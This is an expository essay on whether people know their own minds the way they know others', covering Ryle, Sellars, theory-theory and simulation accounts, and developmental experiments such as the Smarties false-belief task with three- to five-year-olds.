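# Whether We Know Our Own Minds the Way We Know Other Minds

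## What symmetry between knowing oneself and knowing others means

The symmetry thesis holds that attributing a mental state to oneself works like attributing one to another person. Most people assume instead that they know their own beliefs, wishes and intentions directly, and that they have to work out other people's from what those people say and do. Philosophers have debated the thesis since the middle of the twentieth century, and developmental psychologists joined in a few decades later. "Works like" can mean several things, and much of the debate depends on which meaning a writer has in mind.

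Psychologists use a test for young children called the unexpected contents task. An adult shows a girl a crayon box and asks what is inside. "Crayons," she says. The adult opens the box, which turns out to hold candles, and closes it again. The adult then asks what she thought was in the box before anyone opened it (the "self question") and what her friend, who has not seen inside, will think is in it (the "other question").

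The right answer to both questions is "crayons". To give it, the girl has to understand that believing something means taking it to be so, whether or not it is. She also has to attribute a belief she now knows is false to her friend and to her earlier self. Many three-year-olds answer "candles" to both, although an adult would expect the question about the girl's own earlier belief to be easy, since she only has to remember it.

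The self question is about a belief the girl has just given up. A child with perfect access to her present beliefs could still misremember a past one, so a wrong answer does not straightforwardly refute the everyday assumption about knowing one's own mind.

Researchers use "mindreading" or "theory of mind" to mean attributing mental states to others, and "metacognition" to mean representing or judging one's own mental states, such as how sure one is of an answer.

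### Four claims under one name

Attributing mental states to ourselves and attributing them to others could involve the same concepts, the same process, or the same kinds of evidence, or could be equally accurate. The two can easily be alike in one of these respects and differ in another.

A person could use the same concept of belief for herself and for others, but use different processes to find out what she believes and what they believe. Suppose Mara and her brother Tom both walk to the left-hand kitchen drawer to fetch the scissors. When Mara says that each of them believes the scissors are there, she may well mean the same thing in both cases, that the person is in a state that sends them to the drawer and that may be false. But some mechanism in her head might simply read out her own belief, while she has to infer Tom's from where he is walking.

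Without the mechanism, Mara would have to reason in both cases. Her evidence could still differ, because she has a mental picture of the drawer and the words "left-hand one" running through her head, and she has neither for Tom. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) allow for this difference in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. They describe a single system for knowing oneself and knowing others, but list inner speech, bodily feelings and visual imagery as inputs that a person has only in her own case.

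Or suppose Mara's mind is elsewhere and no picture or words come to her. She then has only her own walking to go on, just as she has only Tom's walking when she judges him. Her method is now the same in both cases, but she might still judge herself less accurately than she judges Tom, because she likes to think of herself as someone who knows where the scissors are.

Equal accuracy does not guarantee any of the other symmetries. A read-out mechanism and a chain of reasoning could each be right nine times in ten. Even the concepts could differ. A small child might use "I think it's in the drawer" only to hedge a remark about the drawer, and "Tom thinks it's in the drawer" to describe Tom, and be wrong equally often with both. This matters for the crayon box because the experimenter has only the children's answers. If children fail both questions equally often, that is a symmetry of accuracy,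 and it takes a further argument to conclude that they answer both by the same process.

### Privileged, peculiar and direct access

In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne distinguishes two parts of the everyday assumption that the symmetry thesis opposes. A person has peculiar access to her mental states if she can find out about them in a way that works only in her own case. For example, I can't find out that you have an itch the way I find out that I have one. She has privileged access if her beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's.

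Privilege in this sense only requires knowing one's own mind better than other minds, so a person can have it and still be a poor judge of her own mind. Byrne's example is a beginner at astronomy who mistakes the pole star for Venus. He is bad at knowing whether he sees a planet, but worse at knowing whether the astronomer beside him sees one, since her eyes may be shut or her telescope may point somewhere else.

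A special method of knowing need not be a good one. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued roughly the opposite, that sincere statements about one's own present thoughts avoid the failings of conclusions drawn from evidence because people don't infer them from evidence. Byrne replies with the example of a clairvoyant who finds the winners of horse races popping into his head, without evidence or investigation, and who may still be wrong most of the time. Many writers do not distinguish special security from a special method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses "privileged access" for both together.

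A third notion is direct access, which means access to a mental state without interpretation. Someone who sees wet pavement and concludes that it rained last night learns of the rain indirectly, but on the traditional view, someone in pain does not need to notice anything else first to know it. At least in principle, access can be direct without being peculiar. David Armstrong, who thought that the brain contains a self-scanning process, granted that such a scanner could be linked to somebody else's mind. The person with the scanner would then have direct access to another's thoughts, by a kind of telepathy, but that access would not be peculiar.

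Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, observe that Descartes and Locke, despite their differences, agreed that we know our own minds in a quite different way from other minds. Descartes emphasized how secure self-knowledge is. On a standard reading, he held that a person who attends carefully to her own thoughts can be certain that she is thinking, even if an evil genius is deceiving her about the whole external world. He believed that we can also avoid error about our sensations if we judge no more than we are strictly aware of, though he conceded that this rule is very difficult to keep. Locke was more concerned with the faculty that gives us this knowledge, which he wrote was not literally a sense but was enough like one to deserve the name "internal Sense".

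On the boldest versions of this tradition, a person cannot be mistaken in thinking that she is in a certain mental state (infallibility), and being in the state is enough for knowing that one is in it (omniscience). A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts against both claims. Kate believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, but she actually trusts her mother. So she ascribes to herself an attitude that she lacks and misses one that she has. Few philosophers now defend infallibility or omniscience about all mental states. Many still hold that self-knowledge is more secure than, say, knowledge from perception, and Kate's case doesn't undermine that view. Evidence that people make mistakes about their own minds therefore supports symmetry only if those mistakes are of the same kind as the ones people make about others, or as frequent.

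### Ryle's argument

Gilbert Ryle made the classic case for symmetry in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He criticized the doctrine of a "twofold Privileged Access", which holds that a mind is constantly conscious of everything it does and can also deliberately observe some of its operations through introspection.

He argued that the doctrine of constant consciousness leads to a regress. Suppose I draw an inference and am automatically aware of drawing it, because we are automatically aware of all our mental acts. That awareness is also a mental act, so I must be aware of it too, and so on without end. A defender can stop the regress only by admitting that there are mental acts we are not automatically aware of, but then such awareness is no longer part of what makes an act mental. He also pointed out that people deceive themselves about their motives and sincerely deny being irritated when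 they are. Neither could happen if the doctrine were true.

Introspection fares no better in his hands. It would require attending twice at once, to the sum one is doing and to one's doing of it. Since attention has limits, some acts of introspection must themselves go unobserved, and we must know about those in some other way. Why not suppose that the other way does all the work? Ryle's candidate was memory. Following Hume, he noted that nobody can coolly inspect his own fury, because a man who is coolly inspecting is not furious. He looks back on it, perhaps a second later. If looking back suffices for fury, Ryle saw no reason why it should not suffice for everything else. (On this view the past tense of the self question is no defect of the crayon task, since much of what passes for looking inward is recollection anyway.)

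These arguments are good against the doctrine as Ryle stated it, but less effective against the modest view that we know some of our states directly some of the time. The regress arises only if we know all our states directly, and Ryle himself treated the step from "not always by introspection" to "perhaps never" as an open question.

The symmetry thesis comes from Ryle's positive account. Suppose a teacher decides that one of his pupils is witty and ambitious but lazy. He has read the pupil's work, heard his excuses and conversation, and seen how the rest of the class does. Ryle thinks that nothing important changes if the teacher is judging himself instead. He hears more of the conversation, including the silent part in his head, and is always present when the excuses are made, but he compares himself with others less fairly because he is the one being judged. In principle, then, a person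 finds out about himself in the same way as he finds out about others, using the same concepts and kinds of evidence. Ryle claimed only "approximate parity", since either kind of knowledge can be the more accurate.

Ryle's account is weakest on silent talk. He says that we eavesdrop on our own monologues much as we overhear other people, and he treats the silent ones as more evidence of the same kind. But he admits that nobody else can overhear those, so each of us seems to have peculiar access to them after all. His best examples are also character traits and motives, where few people would insist on special insight, and present thoughts are harder for him to explain. Nichols and Stich object to basing self-knowledge on perceived behaviour and memory, because people can sit quietly, doing almost nothing, and report in accurate detail what they are thinking or how they just solved a problem.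 Byrne also finds the behaviour-only view far too crude, and doubts that Ryle held it.

Ryle explained knowledge of one's present activity differently. A gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed and keeps his coat handy, without having to keep telling himself that it will rain. Similarly, Ryle argued, knowing what one is doing means being ready for the next step and ready to say what it is, without any inner flash of awareness. He may well be right about the flash, but his account leaves open what makes a person's readiness to say "I am thinking about Paris" so reliable, which a psychologist would want to know.

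### Sellars and the story of Jones

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars reached a different kind of symmetry. Where Ryle had dismissed hidden inner episodes as a myth, Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), kept them and asked where we could have got the concept of them. He answered with a story. Imagine ancestors of ours who talk about public objects and can discuss what one another's words mean. They think, but they have no concept of a thought as something going on inside a person. (Sellars presented them as living in the world as Ryle described it, hence the title of a dialogue by Triplett and deVries, *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*)

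One of them, Jones, wants to explain why people behave intelligently even when they are silent. He proposes that inner episodes, modelled on speech, cause their behaviour, including what they say aloud. A physicist similarly posits particles too small to see to explain how gases behave. Jones teaches his theory to the others, who apply it first to their neighbours and then to themselves, using the same kind of behavioural evidence. Finally, through training, each learns to say "I am thinking that it will rain" without checking his behaviour, in situations where that behaviour would support the claim.

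Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* recasts the story as a conditional: if people with those linguistic resources learned that theory and received that training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. The story is meant to show, not as history, that a concept of inner episodes could begin as a theory about other people and later be used in first-person reports that need no observation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, thoughts are theoretical posits, but direct knowledge of one's own is still possible.

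So Sellars's story supports symmetry of concepts, but by its end it no longer supports symmetry of evidence. It doesn't settle whether the process is still shared after the training. This is easy to miss because Nichols and Stich trace to Sellars's essay both the idea that we understand others through a theory and the idea that we understand ourselves through the same theory. Later psychologists who took up the second idea claimed more than Jones's pupils illustrate, namely that self-knowledge remains an inference from theory even when it feels immediate. Also, a story about how people could have acquired a concept is not evidence of how children actually acquire it.

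### Three accounts and what each predicts

Modern discussion has two main proposals about how anyone understands another mind.

Theory-theory is the view that people attribute mental states using a learned body of knowledge that works like a scientific theory, with generalisations that connect what a person sees, believes, wants and does. Its defenders often apply it to knowledge of one's own mind as well. On this view, the girl with the crayon box would work out her own earlier belief from the rule that people who see a crayon box expect crayons.

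Simulation theory is the view that people understand other minds by using their own mind as a model. The girl would imagine seeing the closed box, find herself expecting crayons, and attribute that expectation to her friend.

Simulation of this sort seems to require that she can already recognise her own expectation, which is why it often accompanies the view that self-knowledge comes first. Ryle had attacked an older form of that view in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, an earlier chapter of his book. He argued that someone who has inspected many railway signals and signal-boxes can infer an unseen lever from a moving signal, but someone who has looked inside only one box, and knows nothing about how railway companies standardise their equipment, is generalising from a single case. A person who infers what is in other minds from his own does the same. This objection counts against the claim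 that such inferences justify our beliefs about other people, but not against a psychologist's claim that people in fact form those beliefs this way, because people may well rely on a weak inference.

Nicholson and colleagues distinguish three accounts of how the two abilities are related, and use each to predict how damage or interference could affect those abilities.

| Account | How self-knowledge and mindreading are related | Which ability can fail alone |
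|---|---|---|
| One system serves both | The same concepts and the same inferential machinery handle self and others, with partly different inputs | Neither |
| Self-knowledge comes first | People recognise their own states, then project them onto others by imagination | Mindreading can fail alone; self-knowledge cannot |
| Two separate systems | Distinct brain networks do the two jobs, perhaps with shared concepts | Either |

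Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, divides the field differently, into four accounts. Three accept that we can introspect propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, desires and intentions whose content a sentence can express. The fourth is his own view that we know our attitudes by turning mindreading on ourselves.

The table makes the accounts look more equally testable than they are. A person who has lost both abilities fits the one-system account, but she also fits the self-first account, since someone who cannot recognise her own states has nothing to project. She even fits the two-system account, because two separate systems can break down in the same person. Cases in which one ability survives without the other are more informative. They test the one-system account most severely, because a clear case in either direction would count against it. Its defenders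 can reply that if someone can read others but not herself, the shared system may be intact and the fault may lie in an input that only self-knowledge uses, such as inner speech.

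## How young children misreport their own earlier beliefs

Research on how children understand other people's beliefs led psychologists to ask children about their own. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy, Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses some of it and puts the rest in a green cupboard. When asked where Maxi would look, only 15% of the three-to-four-year-olds chose the blue cupboard, compared with 78% of the four-to-five-year-olds. These figures come from Saltmarsh's doctoral thesis, *Realism and Representation in Children's Early Conception of Mind* (1995).

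The belief in such a test has to be false. If the chocolate had stayed in the blue cupboard, a child could have answered correctly by saying where it was, without thinking about Maxi. For the same reason, the question about the child's own belief always concerns something she no longer believes.

### The first experiments

Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, used a task without a story. It is the same as the crayon-box test, except that the container is a Smarties tube with a pencil inside. Smarties are British sweets that resemble M&M's. Most children between four and five answered "Smarties" to both the self question and the other question. Most children between three and four answered "a pencil".

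Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, say that 70% of three-year-olds get the self question, about their own earlier belief, wrong. They add that this belief is less than ten seconds old, and that three-year-olds are otherwise quite good at recalling things that happened to them.

Perner and colleagues argued that the younger children do not yet understand that a belief can misrepresent the world. They tested this against the possibilities that the children had lost track of the facts, did not know what people normally expect in such a container, or had misunderstood the question. Not knowing what people expect is unlikely to explain errors on the self question, since the child has just said "Smarties" herself.

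Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington ran a similar experiment in 1988 and also found that three-year-olds did badly. Sobel (2023) points out in *Growing out of your own mind* that Perner's team found children did better on the question about themselves, whereas Gopnik and Astington found they did better on the question about someone else. Astington and Gopnik estimated that children become able to attribute a false belief to someone else between three and four, but to themselves only between four and five.

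This matters for the symmetry thesis because, on the everyday assumption, the self question should be much easier than the question about another person. If it is only somewhat easier and most three-year-olds still fail it, that assumption has little support, and if it is harder, the assumption has none. But two experiments with opposite results can't establish that the questions are equally hard, and later researchers pooled many more experiments.

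In *Against the Cartesian view of mind*, Wimmer and Hartl (1991) challenge the assumption that a mind is transparent to itself. In their first experiment, children improved sharply between ages three and five at identifying their own earlier belief. They also got better over those years at explaining what had caused that belief, and at inferring what another person would believe after seeing something misleading. The three abilities may have a common source, but their shared timing is weak evidence for one because children improve at many things between three and five. Wimmer and Hartl's other two experiments, which were controls, are more informative.

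### What else three-year-olds can and cannot report

If three-year-olds had trouble reporting all their past mental states, the cause might be poor memory or the strangeness of being asked about their own minds. Gopnik and Slaughter (1991), in *Young children's understanding of changes in their mental states*, tested several kinds of mental state. In each task they put the child into one state, changed it, and asked her to report the earlier one. In a pretence task, for instance, a child might pretend that a block is a car, then that it is a boat, and then be asked what she pretended at first.

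Three-year-olds reported their past pretences, mental images and perceptions extremely well. They had more trouble with past desires and intentions, and slightly more still with past beliefs. Four-year-olds could generally report all of them.

So three-year-olds can look back on their own minds well enough to understand a question about an earlier mental state and to answer it when the state was a pretence. Gopnik and Slaughter concluded that the children have difficulty understanding the nature of representation. That would explain why they have the most trouble reporting beliefs. The belief that the tube contains Smarties is wrong because there is a pencil inside, whereas pretending that a block is a car is not a mistake. To report her earlier belief, the child has to understand that she was in a state that was supposed to match the facts but did not.

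Three-year-olds found it harder to report a change in what they wanted than a change in what they were pretending. Yet a child who wanted an apple and no longer wants one was never mistaken. So children's difficulty in reporting their earlier beliefs can't be due only to those beliefs having been false, unless their trouble with desires has some other cause.

Barreau and Morton explain the good results with pretence differently. When a child pretends that a banana is a telephone, she has to keep "pretend" attached to the idea from the start, or she would be confused about bananas. An adult is usually pretending along with her, which helps her keep track. But she doesn't have to attach "I think" to the idea that a Smarties tube contains Smarties. On this explanation, the child's concept of belief may be intact, and she lacks only a label marking one particular memory as something she thought.

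Young children are also poor at saying how they learned something, as Gopnik and Peter Graf showed in 1988. Daniela O'Neill and Gopnik followed this up in 1991 with an object hidden in a tunnel. Matsui and colleagues (2006) report that a preschooler found out what the object was by touching it, seeing it or being told. Three-year-olds could identify the object but generally could not explain how they knew what it was. Children get much better at this between three and five.

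*Knowing about sources of knowledge* cites several quite different tasks in which children make similar errors, and argues that misunderstanding the phrase "How do you know?" would not account for all of them. Researchers on children's ideas about the mind usually take the errors as a sign that the children do not understand how seeing or hearing something leads to knowing it.

These experiments avoid a weakness of the Smarties task. The child still has the knowledge that the question is about, and nothing has contradicted it, so she has no outdated belief to recover. But the question is about the origin of her knowledge, and a person could be perfectly aware of what she knows while having no idea where she got it. (Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France and could not say who told them.)

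### Forgetting, misunderstanding and embarrassment

A child may answer "a pencil" simply because she has forgotten what she thought earlier. To check this, Gopnik and Astington used a procedure like the Smarties task, but asked what had been in the container before someone changed its contents, instead of what the child had thought. According to Saltmarsh, even three-year-olds had no difficulty. This control rules out a generally poor memory, but a child who remembers what was in a box could still have forgotten what she believed.

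Wimmer and Hartl's second experiment comes closer to the original task. The child says what she thinks is in the box, and the experimenter opens it to show she is right. The experimenter then takes out the expected contents, puts in something unusual, closes the box and asks the child what she first thought was in it. Three-year-olds answered correctly but then failed the standard test.

The procedure rules out two explanations for the children's mistake. If young children heard "What did you think was in the box?" as "What is in the box?", they would name the new contents here too, and they don't. They also can't be forgetting everything that happened before the surprise, because the same amount happens before it in both versions.

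When the child's belief was true, "What was in the box?" and "What did you think was in the box?" have the same answer, so she could be answering the first question without considering her belief. Wimmer and Hartl saw this problem and thought that three-year-olds did succeed this way. The child has also seen the expected sweets, so she can remember seeing them as well as thinking they were there, and the two versions are not quite equal as tests of memory.

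In a follow-up, Saltmarsh had children identify a false belief within the changed-contents procedure, so that they could no longer succeed by naming what had really been in the box. They still did significantly better than on the standard task. In another experiment, she used a deceptive box that held two contents in turn. A child who takes "What did you think?" to mean "What was inside?" should name the earlier contents, but most of the children named the current ones.

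That result poses a difficulty for Wimmer and Hartl's explanation, because if three-year-olds do not generally treat a question about belief as a question about the past, some of their success in the changed-contents task may come from remembering what they believed.

In case the word "think" confuses children, researchers have also asked them, "What did you say was in the tube?" Barreau and Morton cite Wimmer and Hartl, and a 1995 study by Kevin Riggs and Elizabeth Robinson, for the claim that this wording makes no difference, since children who misreport what they thought also misreport what they said.

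This finding rules out the idea that "think" is just too hard a word, but it is also a problem for the conceptual explanation. A child needs no concept of belief to repeat a word she spoke a few seconds ago. She can also report that she said "Smarties" without understanding that what she said was false. So it doesn't help to reply that false statements misrepresent the world just as false beliefs do, and that children who don't understand misrepresentation will struggle with both. I think Barreau and Morton are right to find the error peculiar.

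Embarrassment is the easiest of the mundane explanations to rule out. Children might know that they had expected Smarties but not want to admit it. In their third experiment, Wimmer and Hartl had each child sit beside a puppet of Kasperl, a German television character known for being silly and getting things wrong. At the end, they asked what Kasperl had thought was in the box. Children had no reason to be embarrassed about saying that Kasperl had been wrong. Three-year-olds still said he had thought the box held its real contents, as often as they said this of themselves.

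### The pull of what is really there

Saltmarsh proposes that young children understand something about false beliefs, but the present state of the world is so much more noticeable to them that it masks this understanding. A child looks at the tube, thinks of the pencil, and says "a pencil". She calls this the reality masking hypothesis. If it is correct, three-year-olds should do better when an experimenter makes their earlier belief more prominent.

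In 1991, Peter Mitchell and Hazel Lacohée asked each child what was in a closed tube. After she said "Smarties", they had her choose a picture of what she thought was inside and post it through a slit in a box. Norman Freeman and Lacohée extended the method in 1995. After the child had seen that the tube held pencils, the experimenter held up the closed tube and asked what she had thought was in it when she posted her picture. Most of the children now answered correctly. Other children, who posted a picture of a cartoon character, improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. They had heard the same reminder about posting a picture, so the reminder alone does not explain the effect.

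Lacohée had a good test of whether the picture merely reminded the child of the word "Smarties". In one version of the experiment the children posted real Smarties instead of a picture, and in one experiment they were allowed to eat the sweets. She described children with their mouths full of chocolate who maintained that they had expected pencils. According to Barreau and Morton's account of her results, 86% of the children who posted a picture of Smarties answered the self question correctly, but with real Smarties the proportion rose only from 30% to 44%.

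The children remembered what they had posted equally well whether it was a picture or real sweets, so those who posted real sweets also had the word "Smarties" available and still gave the wrong answer. Freeman and Lacohée had suggested that pictures might be easier to remember than objects, or that children associate pictures more closely with thoughts. The children's equal recall contradicts the first suggestion. Across six studies with Smarties tubes and egg boxes, Lacohée found that only relevant pictures helped.

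The result also complicates the reality-masking hypothesis. Saltmarsh proposed that when the pull of reality is strong, a belief can compete with it only if the belief is tied to something physical. Real Smarties are physical, so she would have to add that the posted sweets are not tied to the belief because they are not the ones the child imagined in the tube, whereas a picture can depict those imagined sweets. This addition is reasonable, but it does not follow from the original hypothesis.

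Saltmarsh tried another kind of reminder: she filmed children during the task and later played the film back to them. When she showed only the early part, more of them reported their false belief, but the improvement was not statistically significant in two of her three experiments. When she played the whole recording, so that the children heard themselves say what they thought was in the tube, a still larger proportion answered correctly. Two further experiments indicated that the children were judging what they had believed and not just repeating a word from the film. Doing the task in front of a mirror or a live video monitor, meant to make the children more aware of themselves, had no effect.

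Looking in a mirror directs a child's attention to herself but does not help her report her earlier belief. She does better when she watches a recording of herself, which lets her observe her own behaviour much as she might observe another child on television. This fits Ryle's view that people learn about themselves from what they hear themselves say. But the recording may only have revived a memory that she then consulted directly, and we cannot tell from the experiments which happened.

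### How a belief might get lost

Barreau and Morton wanted to know what happens to the child's original idea between her first answer and her second. She first represents the tube as containing Smarties, then, when the pencil appears, as containing a pencil. The first representation may remain in working memory (the small store of information a person is using at the moment) alongside the new one. It may pass into long-term memory as part of a record of the event. Or the new representation may overwrite it, which they call destructive updating.

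Overwriting an old belief is usually sensible, because someone keeping track of where things are rarely needs to remember where they turned out not to be. Barreau and Morton suggest that older children and adults have room to keep both representations and can mark one as "thought" and the other as "seen". A three-year-old may lack the room, or she may be able to mark representations but do so only when the situation requires it.

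Losing the representation can explain why a child has to work out her earlier belief, but not why she fails to do so. An adult who blacked out for a moment and forgot what she had expected to find in the tube would still say "Smarties, presumably", because anyone would expect Smarties in a Smarties tube. Barreau and Morton agree that a child could reconstruct her earlier belief in the same way, and say that three-year-olds seem to lack the "meta-skills" to do it. This is close to what Perner's team said.

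Barreau and Morton designed their experiment to preserve the child's belief before surprising her. The child says there are Smarties in the tube. The experimenter tips the contents into a bag, out of the child's sight, then shows her that the tube is empty and puts it away. The researchers expected this to end an episode in the child's mind, so that she would store a record of it, including her answer. She next says there are Smarties in the bag, and the experimenter opens it to reveal marbles.

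The experimenter asks the child what she thought was in the bag and what is really in it. These questions put her in the same position as the ordinary Smarties task does. The experimenter then asks what she first thought was in the tube, what is in it now and what was really in it before. If the stored record helps, she should do better on the questions about the tube than on those about the bag.

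Thirty nursery-school children, aged three years two months to four years six months, took part, and they repeated the procedure a week later with a pencil in place of the marbles. In a second experiment, 24 children answered the question about reality before the question about belief. A child had to answer both kinds of question correctly to count as a success.

| Session | Correct about the bag | Correct about the tube |
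|---|---|---|
| 30 children, first session | 10 (33%) | 18 (60%) |
| The same children a week later | 21 (70%) | 25 (83%) |
| 24 other children, reality question first | 9 (38%) | 15 (63%) |

In the first session the children did significantly better on the tube than on the bag, as Barreau and Morton had predicted. The second experiment produced almost the same success rates. So children who cannot say what they thought was in the bag can often say what they thought was in the tube, although they have had longer to forget that earlier belief. A child with no concept of belief should not be able to do that, unless she was answering a different question with the same answer.

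The tube also differs from the bag in that children saw the marbles in the bag but only ever saw the tube empty. If three-year-olds go wrong because the real contents distract them, they should find the tube easier for that reason alone. The experiment therefore supports the memory account over the missing-concept account, but does little to distinguish the memory account from reality masking. Practice may also have helped children with the tube questions, which always came after the bag questions.

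A week later, twice as many children succeeded with the bag. They are unlikely to have acquired a new concept of belief from playing one game with a tube, but they may have learned to expect two questions with different answers. Barreau and Morton think this is part of the explanation, and that it led the children to recognize what they thought as a thought.

In the first session, eight of the thirty children also gave both answers the wrong way round, saying that they had thought there were marbles in the bag and that there were really Smarties in it. Experimenters normally exclude children who get the reality question wrong, on the grounds that they are confused about the facts. But these eight were not confused about the facts, since they all correctly worked out that the tube must have contained marbles, although they had never seen any there. They remembered both ideas but could not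 match them to the questions. Seven of the eight went on to succeed with the tube, compared with only two of the twelve who had made the more usual errors with the bag. In a further sample of 80 children, 22 gave reversed answers.

Barreau and Morton had supposed that a child with two unmarked ideas gives the more recent one first. If so, asking the reality question first should turn reversed answers into correct ones. Reversed answers almost vanished in the second experiment, but more children gave the real contents as the answer to both questions, rather than answering both correctly. To explain this, Barreau and Morton proposed two temporary stores, one for what the child currently perceives and one for what she has inferred or retrieved, and suggested that asking about reality clears the outdated idea from the second. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after their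 prediction had failed, and with samples of 30 and 24 children it needs an independent test.

The theory does explain the posted pictures well. On this account, a picture of Smarties represents the very sweets the child believes are in the tube, so she stores her belief together with the act of posting. Real Smarties are obviously not the ones in the tube, so she remembers posting them as a separate event, and that memory does not include her belief.

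This matters for the symmetry thesis because a stored record helps a child only with her own beliefs. She has no memory of having had Maxi's. Barreau and Morton accept this and doubt that their method would work for questions about other people, though they suggest asking a child repeatedly what a character thinks as the story goes along. If they are right, a three-year-old might give similar wrong answers about her own earlier belief and someone else's for partly different reasons. She might fail the question about herself because she has lost a memory and cannot replace it by reasoning, and the question about the other person because she cannot do the reasoning in the first place.

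### Whether failure shows a missing concept

Bloom and German (2000) argue in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that psychologists should not use false-belief tasks to decide whether a child has a theory of mind. They mostly discuss tasks about other people, but say their arguments apply equally to questions about the child's own earlier belief.

Their first reason is that a child needs more than the concept of belief to pass the test. She also has to follow what happens, remember it and understand the question. Above all, she has to set aside something she knows to be true, and three-year-olds are bad at this even in tasks that don't involve beliefs.

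Deborah Zaitchik found a similar error with photographs. An experimenter takes a picture of a scene, changes the scene, and asks what is in the picture. Three-year-olds tend to describe the scene as it is now. In an experiment by Riggs, Robinson and colleagues, young children had trouble saying where an object would be if some event had not happened, a task that involves neither a belief nor a picture.

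Daniel Roth and Alan Leslie removed even the hypothetical element. They hid a box and a basket behind a screen, with a marble in the box. In front of the screen, they put another marble in a second box and then moved it to a second basket. The child only had to say where the marble behind the screen was, but three-year-olds failed. If a marble they can see interferes with their answer about a hidden one, it is not surprising that a pencil interferes with their memory of having expected Smarties.

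Bloom and German's second reason is that children show an understanding of other minds well before they pass the false-belief task. In an experiment by O'Neill, two-year-olds watched somebody put an attractive toy on a high shelf. When they later wanted help getting it down, they were more likely to name the toy and point to it if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there. They seem to have taken account of what the parent knew.

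Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, review experiments in which researchers observe what children do spontaneously instead of asking them questions. They think the results suggest that infants can attribute false beliefs to others as early as their second year. But no one can ask an infant what she used to think, so this evidence bears on how children understand their own beliefs only if one already assumes that they use the same concept for themselves and for others.

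The nearest equivalent for a child's own mind is Gopnik and Slaughter's finding about pretence, images and perceptions. A three-year-old who reports these correctly has some grasp of her own mental life, even if she misreports what she earlier believed was in the Smarties box.

Gopnik wrote that easier versions of the task reveal at most a "fragile and fragmentary" understanding in some three-year-olds under some conditions. Simplifying the task lets children pass perhaps six months to a year younger, and someone who believes in a conceptual change at about four can accept that it happens somewhat earlier. Bloom and German concede this point. They rely more on their claim that any false-belief task is inherently hard, because beliefs are supposed to be true and a child has to override that expectation.

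Those who think three-year-olds fail the standard task because they lack a concept can cite the changed-contents task against Bloom and German. Three-year-olds pass it, although it demands roughly as much attention and language as the standard task, so those demands can't explain why they fail the standard one. Bloom and German can accept this, since the belief in the changed-contents task is true and the child doesn't have to override anything. Both sides expect three-year-olds to pass when the belief is true and fail when it is false.

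A task in which the belief is false and the child gets some help with it separates the two sides better. The posted pictures, the complete recordings and the tube in Barreau and Morton's experiment are all tasks of this kind, and in each, many children who would have failed the standard test succeed. These results favour Bloom and German, at least against the strong claim that three-year-olds have no idea that they can have been wrong. They are consistent with the weaker claim that children's grasp of this idea is recent and weak, and that they cannot yet use it without support.

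Passing the test may not show much either. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) examine the argument that standard tasks greatly overestimate what four-year-olds understand, and that children of that age may answer correctly without using a concept of belief. If that is right, children change how they answer a particular sort of question at age four, and their concepts could change earlier or later.

### Past beliefs and present ones

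Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, concluded from the children's errors that the apparent directness of self-knowledge is an illusion. Her evidence is that many three-year-olds are consistently wrong about some of their immediately past mental states. Extending the conclusion to present states requires a further premise.

A child who misreports her belief only a few seconds later may still have been directly aware of it while she had it, because people are aware of many things that they don't store. Three-year-olds even misreport the word they have just said, and nobody would conclude from this that they couldn't hear themselves say it.

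A better argument concerns the concept of belief. If a three-year-old does not understand that beliefs can be false, she lacks the adult concept of belief, and so she cannot know that she believes something now, however clearly she might be aware of it in some other sense. This argument is valid, but it depends on the claim that she lacks the concept, and the posted pictures and the bag experiment put that claim in doubt.

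A child's knowledge of her own present beliefs is hard to test directly. Saltmarsh opens her first chapter with Wittgenstein's remark that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no significant first-person present form. A child can say that she believed something false, but she can't sensibly say that she believes something false now, because she gives up a belief when she finds out it is false. When an experimenter asks what she thinks is in the tube, her answer will match what she takes to be in it, so she can answer correctly by thinking about the tube without thinking about her own mind.

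For that reason, neither the child's first answer, "Smarties", nor her second, "a pencil", is evidence of whether she knew what she believed when she gave the first.

Ignorance is easier to study than false belief, because a person can be ignorant of something and aware of their ignorance at the same time. Sobel describes a 2017 study by Paul Harris, Yang and Cui of how two- and three-year-olds talk about knowledge. Most children of that age fail the Smarties task. The children in the study were more likely to say that they didn't know something than that someone else didn't. They were also more likely to ask whether other people knew something than whether they knew it themselves. Sobel takes this as a sign that young children have some first-person access to their own states of knowledge.

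A small child may say "I don't know" simply because no answer comes to her, without attributing ignorance to herself. The pattern in her questions is harder to explain that way, because it suggests that she treats other people as possible sources of information she lacks. This evidence is modest, but it concerns what children know about their minds at the time of speaking.

John Flavell and colleagues reported in 1995 that until the age of seven or eight, children often fail to identify their own recent thoughts or what the thoughts were about. By that age they have been passing the Smarties task for several years, so their difficulty can hardly be that they don't know beliefs can be false. They may well struggle because a passing thought leaves little behind for them to report. The three-year-old with the Smarties tube failed to report a belief she had given up, but she could have been fully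 aware of it until the pencil appeared.

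## Whether errors about self and others disappear at the same age

Most young three-year-olds get both the self question and the other question wrong, and most children approaching five get both right. If children acquire a single concept of belief and apply it to themselves and others, the two errors should disappear at the same age. Psychologists have pooled many small experiments to test this and have reached two different conclusions.

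### What fading together would mean

The two questions might be equally hard, with the same proportion of preschoolers answering each correctly. Children might improve at both at the same rate. Or the children who get one right might be the same ones who get the other right.

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose 20% of children who have just turned three answer the question about another person correctly, and 80% of those who are nearly five, while the figures for the question about themselves are 35% and 65%. Both questions average 50%, so they look equally hard, but the younger children do better on the self question and the older children do worse on it. If children instead always mastered the self question six months after the question about another person, they would improve at the same rate on both, but the self question would be harder throughout.

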